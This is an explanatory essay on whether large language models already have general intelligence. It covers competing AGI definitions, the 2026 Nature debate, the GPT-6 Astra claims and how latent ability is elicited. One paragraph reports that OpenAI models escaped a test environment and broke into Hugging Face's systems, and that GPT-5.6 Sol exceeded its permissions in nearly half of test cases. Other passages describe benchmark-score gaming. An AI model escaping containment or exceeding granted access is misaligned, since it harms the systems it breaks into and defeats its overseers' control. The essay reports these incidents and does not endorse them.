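# Is artificial general intelligence already present in current AI models, or still to come from scaling?

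## The question and the terms it turns on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad cognitive ability at roughly human level. Definitions differ on how broad the ability must be, which humans set the level, and how independently the system must work. As Todd recounts in *Do we already have AGI?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel brought the term into use in the 2000s as a contrast to "narrow" AI, such as a program that only plays chess. Today the argument is mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers hold that these models already have general intelligence and that people draw it out by using them well. Others expect it only from larger training runs, or from methods that nobody has found yet.

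In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Many researchers said that it does not. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked what "smarter than humans" could mean before anyone has said which humans, at what, and with what tools and memory.

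### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AGI is here may mean that a model by itself is already generally intelligent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds this view and told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, "We got AGI when we started to have language." Someone else may mean that a person and a model working together reach a general intelligence that neither shows alone. People who say that AGI is still to come usually mean that a later model from a larger training run will have it.

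These claims can all be true at once. In an invented example, researchers agree to call a model generally intelligent if it can solve 70 of 100 varied tasks. Today's model solves 45 when someone just types in the questions. When a skilled user words the questions more clearly, tells the model to check its work and lets it try again, the same model solves 72. Its larger successor solves 74 without such help and 90 with it. Today's model therefore already has the ability but shows it only with a skilled user's help, while its successor will show it without that help.

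Researchers call the ability to do the 27 extra tasks latent, meaning that the model has it but does not show it in ordinary use, and that someone can bring it out within a stated budget of effort. Elicitation means bringing out latent ability through prompting, repeated attempts, light further training or human guidance. Scaling means increasing the computation, data or parameters used in training. Scaling may increase a model's latent ability, but how much of it anyone sees depends on elicitation.

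The claims can still conflict. Anyone who holds that AGI will come *only* from larger runs contradicts Agüera y Arcas. Much also depends on what the skilled user did. If he reworded the questions in a way that already did the hard part, or picked the right answer out of five because he knew it, then some of the 27 tasks are his work, and the model alone may fall short of 70. That would undo the claim about the model, though not the claim about the pair.

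A common version of the view that AGI is here holds that the "raw" intelligence exists and lacks only the right software around it. Todd replies that some of the gaps seem to be in raw skill, which is an empirical question. He also argues that if nobody has built the software yet, nobody has AGI yet. Experiments can't settle this second point, because it depends on what "having" an ability means.

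### How developers make a model and how people use it

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the developer has a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If someone gives it a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

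Post-training turns a base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Researchers disagree about how much this stage elicits what the base model could already do and how much it is capability creation, meaning a change that lets a model do what it could not practically do before. Outsiders can rarely tell with commercial models. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits Astra jointly to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to behave as its makers intend). Fried adds that Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000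 specialised chips.

In ordinary use, a model's parameters stay fixed, and it works from them and from the text in front of it, called its context. More computation can still improve the results. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers from which something else selects the best. The computation used this way is called inference compute. Because the model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, it can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

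The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives a model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. It can greatly affect a model's score, as Astra's results show on ARC-AGI-3, a test that drops a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, which discards the model's internal reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent in a set-up that let the same model keep that reasoning. Both scores measure the model together with its harness, rather than the parameters alone.

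### Four definitions of AGI

The oldest and most abstract of the four comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. An intelligent agent would also notice after a while if the coins were biased, and would change its guess. The intelligence of an agent π is then its expected reward added up over every environment μ that a computer could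 simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects that justification. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a usable test from the definition is not straightforward.

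Two features of the measure matter more for the present question. The formula doesn't set a score at which a system becomes an AGI, and it places no limit on what counts as an agent. Legg and Hutter allow for "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard", so a person using a chatbot would qualify as a single agent. They also note that, given enough time, a system can solve a hard problem by trying a vast number of solutions, which takes little intelligence. Any assessment of intelligence therefore has to consider how fast the system learns and how much time and how many attempts it is given. The same problem arises whenever someone claims to have drawn a hidden ability out of a model.

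OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard for both breadth and independence. On Todd's reading, employers would have to prefer the AI to a person for almost any job. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, criticise the reference to economic value as a value judgement about which work matters. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions in economic value without being generally intelligent. That is a good argument against measuring AGI by profit, but a weaker one against the charter, since an iPhone does not outperform people at most jobs. In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI instead speaks of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which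 omits both work and autonomy.

Morris and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid in *Levels of AGI* (2023). One axis is generality. A system is either narrow or general, and "general" means it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other axis is performance, for which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the cut-offs. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system exceeds everyone. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of the time below all of these, at "Emerging AGI", and according to Todd they kept that rating in a 2025 update. Both sides can quote this label, because it contains "AGI" but marks a level that most people would not call AGI.

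According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality also comes in degrees, and they proposed five levels of it. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), says that existing measures don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or robustly compare systems with people.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from performance, on a scale from AI as a tool to AI as an agent that works alone. A system can therefore rank high on performance while a person stays in charge of it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) supports this separation because it treats autonomy as partly a design decision. A developer can build a very capable agent that stops regularly for the user's feedback.

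Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they test for it with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten domains, each worth 10 per cent: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Overall scores rose from 27 per cent for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 57 per cent for GPT-5, released in 2025. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and scored 7 out of 10 in on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-4 had scored 0. Both models scored zero in long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning from experience.

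A total score can hide a zero like that. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system scoring 90 per cent overall with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes balance across the domains part of the score itself.

These figures are now out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the scores from the original paper. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 per cent in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues might not give it full credit for memory. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to make up for a missing ability,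 such as a very long context in place of long-term memory or a search tool in place of reliable recall.

### Where a human may take part

| Definition | What it requires | Human in the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments; no threshold for AGI | Allowed: anything can be the agent, including a person at a keyboard |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Ruled out as a regular part of the work: the system must be "highly autonomous" |
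| *Levels of AGI* | For "Competent AGI", the level of the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Allowed: autonomy has its own scale |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The level of a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains | Unclear |

The last entry reflects a gap in the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues test cognitive ability and leave out autonomous action, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that they do not state whether performance that depends on prompting is enough. A generous reading could allow an expert to spend an hour finding a prompt that works, while a strict one would give the model the question as a human test-taker would get it.

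Judging a person and a model as a team also makes a human-level bar easy to clear, because a team that includes a well-educated adult can reach that adult's level without the model's help. Human performance also varies with the tools available. A reader commenting on Todd's essay points out that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without. So a claim about what a person and a model can do together needs its own baseline. The usual baseline is the better of the person alone and the model alone, and the amount by which the team outperforms it is called human-AI synergy.

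## The argument that current models already have general intelligence

The claim that AGI has arrived is older than Astra. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the chatbots of that year to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers far outdid ENIAC in speed, memory and reliability, but ENIAC already had the essential property of being programmable for general purposes. They argued that the chatbots of 2023 had likewise already crossed from narrow to general intelligence, even though they invented citations and got simple sums wrong.

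Agüera y Arcas and Norvig found generality in five respects: the topics a model can discuss, the tasks it can attempt, the kinds of data it can process, the languages it can use, and its ability to follow new instructions. Their argument depends mostly on the last of these. A model can learn a task from a description or a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Earlier systems did only what their engineers had trained them to do, whereas a chatbot can attempt anything a user can describe. They concluded that the leading models were competent at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", provided that someone can put the task into words and measure the result.

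They didn't say how well a model must perform to count as competent. The models of 2023 could attempt almost any task, but they did many of them badly. In the later test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4, released that year, did poorly overall and scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which is roughly what in-context learning was supposed to demonstrate.

### The case in *Nature*

By 2026 the models were much better, and the argument could rest on depth as well as breadth. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the question in the title of their invited comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The four writers were a philosopher, a linguist and two specialists in machine learning and data science.

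The argument starts from the premise that people have general intelligence, which not everyone in the field accepts. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied by distinguishing general intelligence from universal intelligence.

Chen and colleagues next define a generally intelligent system informally as one that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", then refine this definition by looking at clear cases. Humans clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, although it beats everyone at arithmetic. In their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and enough depth, meaning strong performance within those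 domains. The clear cases show roughly how much is enough, but they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

They then reject four requirements that people often add for general intelligence, according to Erika Johnson, writing for their university. The first is perfection, since even experts have gaps in their own fields. The second is mastery of every cognitive task, which no individual has. The third is a mind that works like a human one, and the fourth is superintelligence, meaning ability beyond that of any person.

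Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The first, which they name after the Turing test, requires basic literacy and the ability to hold an adequate conversation. The second requires expert performance: winning gold medals at academic olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasoning competently about creative and practical matters. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that the best models meet the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third of a machine because very few people meet it.

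The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals do. We judge whether other people understand from what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and each new piece of evidence adds to the case. Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines, including large language models (LLMs), the same way. A sceptic can always predict that models will fail at tasks just beyond their current abilities, but Chen and colleagues call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". They conclude that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do, too".

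Some steps in the argument are weaker than others. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". In the discussion on Daily Nous, Daniel Story raises a related problem with how Chen and colleagues treat the body. Critics say that a mind without a body can't be generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues call this demand anthropocentric, replying that people would credit intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But their own starting definition measures a system against what humans can do, so Story asks why it should leave out controlling a body. His objection has limited force because several standard definitions of AGI cover only non-physical tasks. It does mean that Chen and colleagues' comment supports a weaker conclusion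 than "AGI" suggests to many readers, and a much weaker one than OpenAI's charter would require.

The reply about learning speed is also only partly convincing. A child learns a word from a few examples, while a language model needs vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to get there is as good as one who took a single year. The two may be equally good at chess, but if they both took up a new game, the faster learner would probably do better, and learning new things is part of what people mean by general intelligence. So how quickly a trained model learns something unfamiliar matters more than how much text it was trained on.

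### Whether it matters that someone has to ask

One objection is that language models don't form goals of their own or start anything unprompted, which bears on whether people draw intelligence out of models or supply it themselves. Chen and colleagues concede that models lack this autonomy, and add that even a coding agent, which can write features and fix bugs by itself, typically starts only when a user gives it a task. But they deny that this counts against the model's intelligence. They compare the model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked, which would be intelligent even though it never began a conversation. They think that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but that intelligence can exist without it, though it is easy to assume otherwise because the two come together in people.

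A model's need for a prompt does not by itself show whether an ability belongs to the model or to the user. If a chemist asks an oracle how to make a compound and gets back a complete and correct procedure, the oracle has supplied the chemistry. It would be odd to credit the chemist with the procedure just because she had to ask for it.

But the oracle in this example is always right. If the chemist had to divide the problem into steps for it, or pick out the one procedure that works, she would be doing some of the chemistry herself. The comparison therefore applies only to a model that, once asked, doesn't need someone to frame the problem, choose among its answers or catch its mistakes.

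Will Conner, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them adaptively. He objects that Chen and colleagues never argue against this view and only explain why someone might believe it by mistake. He is right that the oracle doesn't settle the matter, since anyone who shares his view can say that the oracle is intelligent but not *generally* intelligent.

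Part of Conner's condition can be tested, however, and newer systems meet some of it. The ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions, so a system has to work out its goal for itself. Models have also pursued aims that nobody gave them. Fried mentions the disclosure in July 2026 that OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, exceeded its permissions in almost half of the test cases, while Astra never did so in the company's security evaluations. In these tests a person had still set the original task, so Chen and colleagues' concession remains accurate, but current models don't only do what someone has spelled out.

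### Test scores and unfamiliar problems

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the long version of a reply they published in *Nature*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised large language models for years. The three accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term AGI, which they say originally meant robust competence that carries over to new situations. They cite Legg and Hutter, whose measure supports them less than they suggest because it has no pass mark and so gives no grounds for saying that a system has failed.

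Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly argue that a high score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, can come from practice on similar problems as well as from general ability. Developers have a strong financial incentive to score well, and some train their models on material that closely resembles the tests. The paper's examples include Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting conversational tricks and gullible judges. It also cites a study by Gu and colleagues in which medical models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after small changes to the cases. A model that still answers correctly without the relevant information can't have been reasoning from that information.

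Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly answer this, since the games are meant to be unfamiliar. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels. Simple recall of stored answers is a poor explanation for that, but practice on similar games might explain some of it. Outsiders can't check how much practice Astra had. Greg Kamradt, who heads the foundation behind the test, called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but wrote that it doesn't prove AGI. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and the score depended heavily on the harness.

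The worry about gamed tests has gained support. Live Science describes how Astra's published figures changed around its launch. The ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6 per cent in a draft for journalists to 99.9 per cent on the website, and OpenAI changed the reported rate of hallucination (confident false statements) from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent and then back again. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who research AI at Stanford, blamed "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a test with slightly different prompts, software or amounts of computation to get the best possible score. Scores obtained that way show a model's peak performance and are a poor guide to how it will behave for someone who just types in a question.

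Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite studies that found AI able to do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, and an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. This is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because the studies date from 2023 and Acemoglu's number is a forecast. Productivity also depends on how quickly firms reorganise their work, which may lag years behind what a model can do.

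After models solved several of the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, that the models had mostly searched and recombined known techniques at speed, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society noted on 10 September that the proof still needed independent scrutiny, and that it came from an internal model more capable than Astra. If the proof is correct, obscurity can't explain why the problem had stayed open. The model may still have recombined known techniques, but human mathematicians do a lot of that too.

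### Judging intelligence by its results

Some critics argue that good answers don't establish intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues recall a 1964 experiment in which psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from those without. The birds then sorted pictures they had never seen, but this doesn't show that they could reason abstractly. Loru and colleagues found something similar in language models. When people and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, their ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give a firm verdict even when told that the matter was uncertain.

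Chen and colleagues accept that an intelligent system may work differently from a human mind, so a difference in process isn't enough to refute them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish prescriptive from empirical criticism. Prescriptive critics require a system to pass the test and also to be built in a certain way. Empirical critics predict that a system built in the wrong way will fail somewhere, which a good enough test can check. The news study supports an empirical criticism, because the difference in process showed up in the models' behaviour as overconfidence.

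That weakness has shrunk but not disappeared. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured a hallucination rate of 51 per cent for Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor. Chen and colleagues answer complaints about hallucination by arguing that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. A reader on Daily Nous points out that, unlike the models, a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where her own knowledge runs out, so her listeners know when to be careful.

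Eryk Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at Cambridge, makes a more basic objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026). He traces the case in *Nature* to functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Engineers now build language models to produce text that looks like the product of thought. He argues that it is circular to treat that text as evidence of thought, because the builders and the judges are using the same test. When a model passes the bar exam, he would say only that it behaves as if it knows the law.

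This objection works well against the Turing test. Erika Johnson mentions an experiment at the University of California San Diego in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. No system can be more human than a human, so the test was measuring skill at seeming human. A model could learn this skill from human writing whether or not it had general intelligence.

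The objection is weaker for tasks like programming and mathematical proof, where an answer can look right and still be wrong. A program may crash and a proof may contain an error, however fluently the model wrote them. Salvaggio largely accepts this for code, where he finds it hard to distinguish a machine that behaves as if it can program from one that can. So his argument weakens some kinds of evidence, especially conversation, but not others.

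In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a version of the objection that is harder to answer. He imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Behaviour therefore can't define intelligence, though it can be evidence of it. Maudlin agrees that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, but he says the inference has to use everything we know, including that other people have brains like ours and that engineers built language models to produce good text. He compares this to shopping for fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but anyone who knew that a factory was making convincing imitations would look more closely.

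Maudlin accepts the form of reasoning that Chen and colleagues use and disputes only how much it establishes. He thinks the same exam result is weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in effect agree, noting that a person who passes a law exam can usually handle a range of related work, whereas developers may have tuned a model narrowly to the kinds of questions in the exam. Sceptics can therefore fairly ask for stronger evidence from machines, on problems further from their training, as long as a machine could in principle meet that standard.

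Alfredo Vannacci's standard seems to fail that condition. In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we don't know how the human mind produces its behaviour, but we do know that a language model works by predicting tokens. He thinks this explains what the model does without any appeal to understanding. By his standard, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for to establish AGI. Yet everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, so no machine whose workings we knew could qualify. Saying that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain how it finds a particular proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the comment, told Erika Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

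### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

The public claims of September 2026 included much less argument. Greg Brockman offered no test for his belief that OpenAI had reached AGI, and Spyglass reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at Astra's launch. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), he said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that it hadn't turned out that way.

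Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

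Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked whether Huang had a financial reason to declare AGI. Huang does have one, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. That is a good reason to give his claim little weight, but it doesn't affect what Astra can do.

Marcus has faced criticism in turn. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), from the market research firm Forrester, points out that he helped write the ten-domain definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. He answered Huang instead with ten tasks from a bet, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence than AGI. He had agreed the tasks with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, and they counted success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. Forrester has a point about the difficulty. But Marcus and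 Brundage set the tasks and the pass mark before Astra existed, so their test is less open to the charge of moving the goalposts than one devised after seeing what a model can do.

AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, tried to supply what Brockman and Huang had left out. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed. No chatbot could take some of these, such as the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For others, including Turing's original imitation game, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements. Citing the Navier–Stokes proof as evidence about Astra would make that mistake. The comparison leaves the claim about Astra more unproven than refuted, because Astra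 has yet to take many of the proposed tests.

### Uneven ability and "Jagged AGI"

Astra's test results vary widely. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which asks a system to carry out business procedures across several applications. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap between these scores means little by itself, and comparing models on the same test is more informative. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor in independent tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

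Chen and colleagues expect some unevenness and don't think it matters much. They argue that children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, in different amounts and with different strengths, and that machines should be allowed the same variation. But human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do research mathematics can almost certainly also follow a simple story, remember yesterday's conversation and notice when a plan isn't working. Employers and teachers rely on this when they infer many skills from one exam. That inference is much less safe for a model, so brilliant results on some tasks are weaker evidence that it can do others.

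How much a particular gap matters also depends on whether something else can fill it. GPT-5, for example, scored zero on long-term memory storage. Brockman told Stratechery that he sees how a system remembers as a detail. He cares more about whether it can learn from its user and adapt, and he was surprised by how far models get by writing notes to themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues would see the notes as a way round a missing ability. Their complaint would be prescriptive, in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's sense, if a system with notes did everything that a system with built-in memory does, but empirical if notes can't capture some things, such as a skill that improves with practice.

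Later in 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried to describe the remaining gaps from his own use of a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do on a computer. He judged Fable "almost" there and called it "Jagged AGI". He wrote that the gaps were harder to describe because simple errors and hallucinations were no longer the main problem.

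Some of Mollick's tasks went almost perfectly. He asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, for which he knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked first time. He also asked it to launch a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for 20 minutes' work a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get such a plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before the business opened, partly because the systems it needed weren't in place, so the test showed that Fable can plan a business but not whether it can run one.

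Other tasks exposed weaknesses. Mollick asked Fable for an enjoyable website based on a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable assembled material on 35 major works and used other AI agents to criticise the text and check the facts, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also explained why a poem's rhythm mattered without considering what Auden had said about it. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

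The same thing happened when Fable wrote a research paper on a question it chose itself. It found that new company registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about the same proportion when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. On a first read, Mollick judged the paper better than what he expects from second-year doctoral students. But Fable never properly registered its methods in advance, as he had asked, and wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. A second model, GPT-6 Pro, reviewed it and twice found problems that needed fixing, and no human has fully checked the results.

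One person ran these trials, on tasks he chose himself and with no human comparison group. They still bear on the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models depend on human scaffolding, with people formulating the tasks, evaluating the results and correcting them. Fable needed little help formulating tasks. It turned a short request into a business plan, and in the research task it also found the question. Other AI agents checked the facts on the Auden site, and another model reviewed the paper, so people don't have to do all the evaluation. But no AI in these trials caught that an accurate website was dull, or that a paper had grown far too long.

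Mollick spent less than an hour on the paper, and his complaint about the website took only a sentence or two. That is little more effort than asking an oracle. But he could make the complaint only because he recognised that the course was dull, and a user without that judgement might have published the first version.

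## What it takes to show that an ability is latent

When a model fails at a task, anyone who believes it already has general intelligence can reply that the ability is there but nobody has brought it out yet. This is true of any language model in a trivial sense, because the model gives some probability to every possible next token and therefore to every possible text, including a correct proof of any theorem that has one. But this is also true of a model that has learned nothing. An untrained model that treats all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary alike will write out a given 500-token proof about once in 10^2349 attempts, and nobody would credit it with mathematical ability for that.

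A claim that an ability is latent therefore needs to specify a budget for eliciting it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, introduce the term accessible support for the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. This set depends on the model and on how people get answers from it, how they recognise a good one and how much computation they have. A laboratory that can run a million attempts and check them automatically may reach a behaviour that a student with a chatbot never sees. Li and Liu offer the concept as a diagnostic aid and give no single formula for measuring it, so anyone who uses it has to choose a budget and report it.

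On one definition, training elicits a capability when it makes behaviours within the model's accessible support (those it can already produce in practice) more likely, and creates a capability when it adds new behaviours to that support. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either.

### Four degrees of reach

Li and Liu divide behaviours into four regimes. One covers behaviours that a model *readily produces* in ordinary use, such as keeping to a requested format. Further training only makes these behaviours more dependable.

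Other behaviours are *rare but reachable*. The model usually fails but succeeds on one of many attempts, and anyone who can recognise the success can select it or train the model to repeat it. Li and Liu warn that people easily mistake this for a new ability, because the improvement can be large and sudden. In the usual form of reward training, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A rare answer with a high enough reward can then become more likely than a common one, and test scores jump, even though the model could give that answer before training.

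A behaviour lies *behind a barrier* when the model has to get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps to reach it. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If a program checks each step and lets the model redo any it gets wrong, the model needs about two tries per step, or 40 in all. The model is the same in both cases, but the second procedure keeps the correct steps instead of starting over after a mistake. Li and Liu's ways of getting past a barrier include search, feedback on single steps, tools and interaction with an environment.

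The remaining behaviours are *out of reach*. No example or attempt ever comes close to them, so training has nothing to copy or reward. Li and Liu define this regime mathematically by a probability of zero, but language models almost never assign exactly zero to anything, so almost no behaviour would qualify. Their more practical description is better, because it defines a behaviour as out of reach relative to a given model, budget and training process. More data or a different design may bring it closer.

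Which of these regimes a problem falls into depends on how many attempts the budget allows. The 20-step problem is behind a barrier at a thousand attempts but merely rare at ten million, so it is pointless to ask whether an ability is latent without specifying the number of attempts.

### Counting attempts

The simplest budget is a number of attempts, and pass@k measures what it buys. If a single attempt is correct with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

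pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An answer with a probability of one in 100 has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. An answer with a probability of one in a million has only about a 0.01 per cent chance of appearing in 100 attempts, and would need roughly a million attempts to reach 63 per cent.

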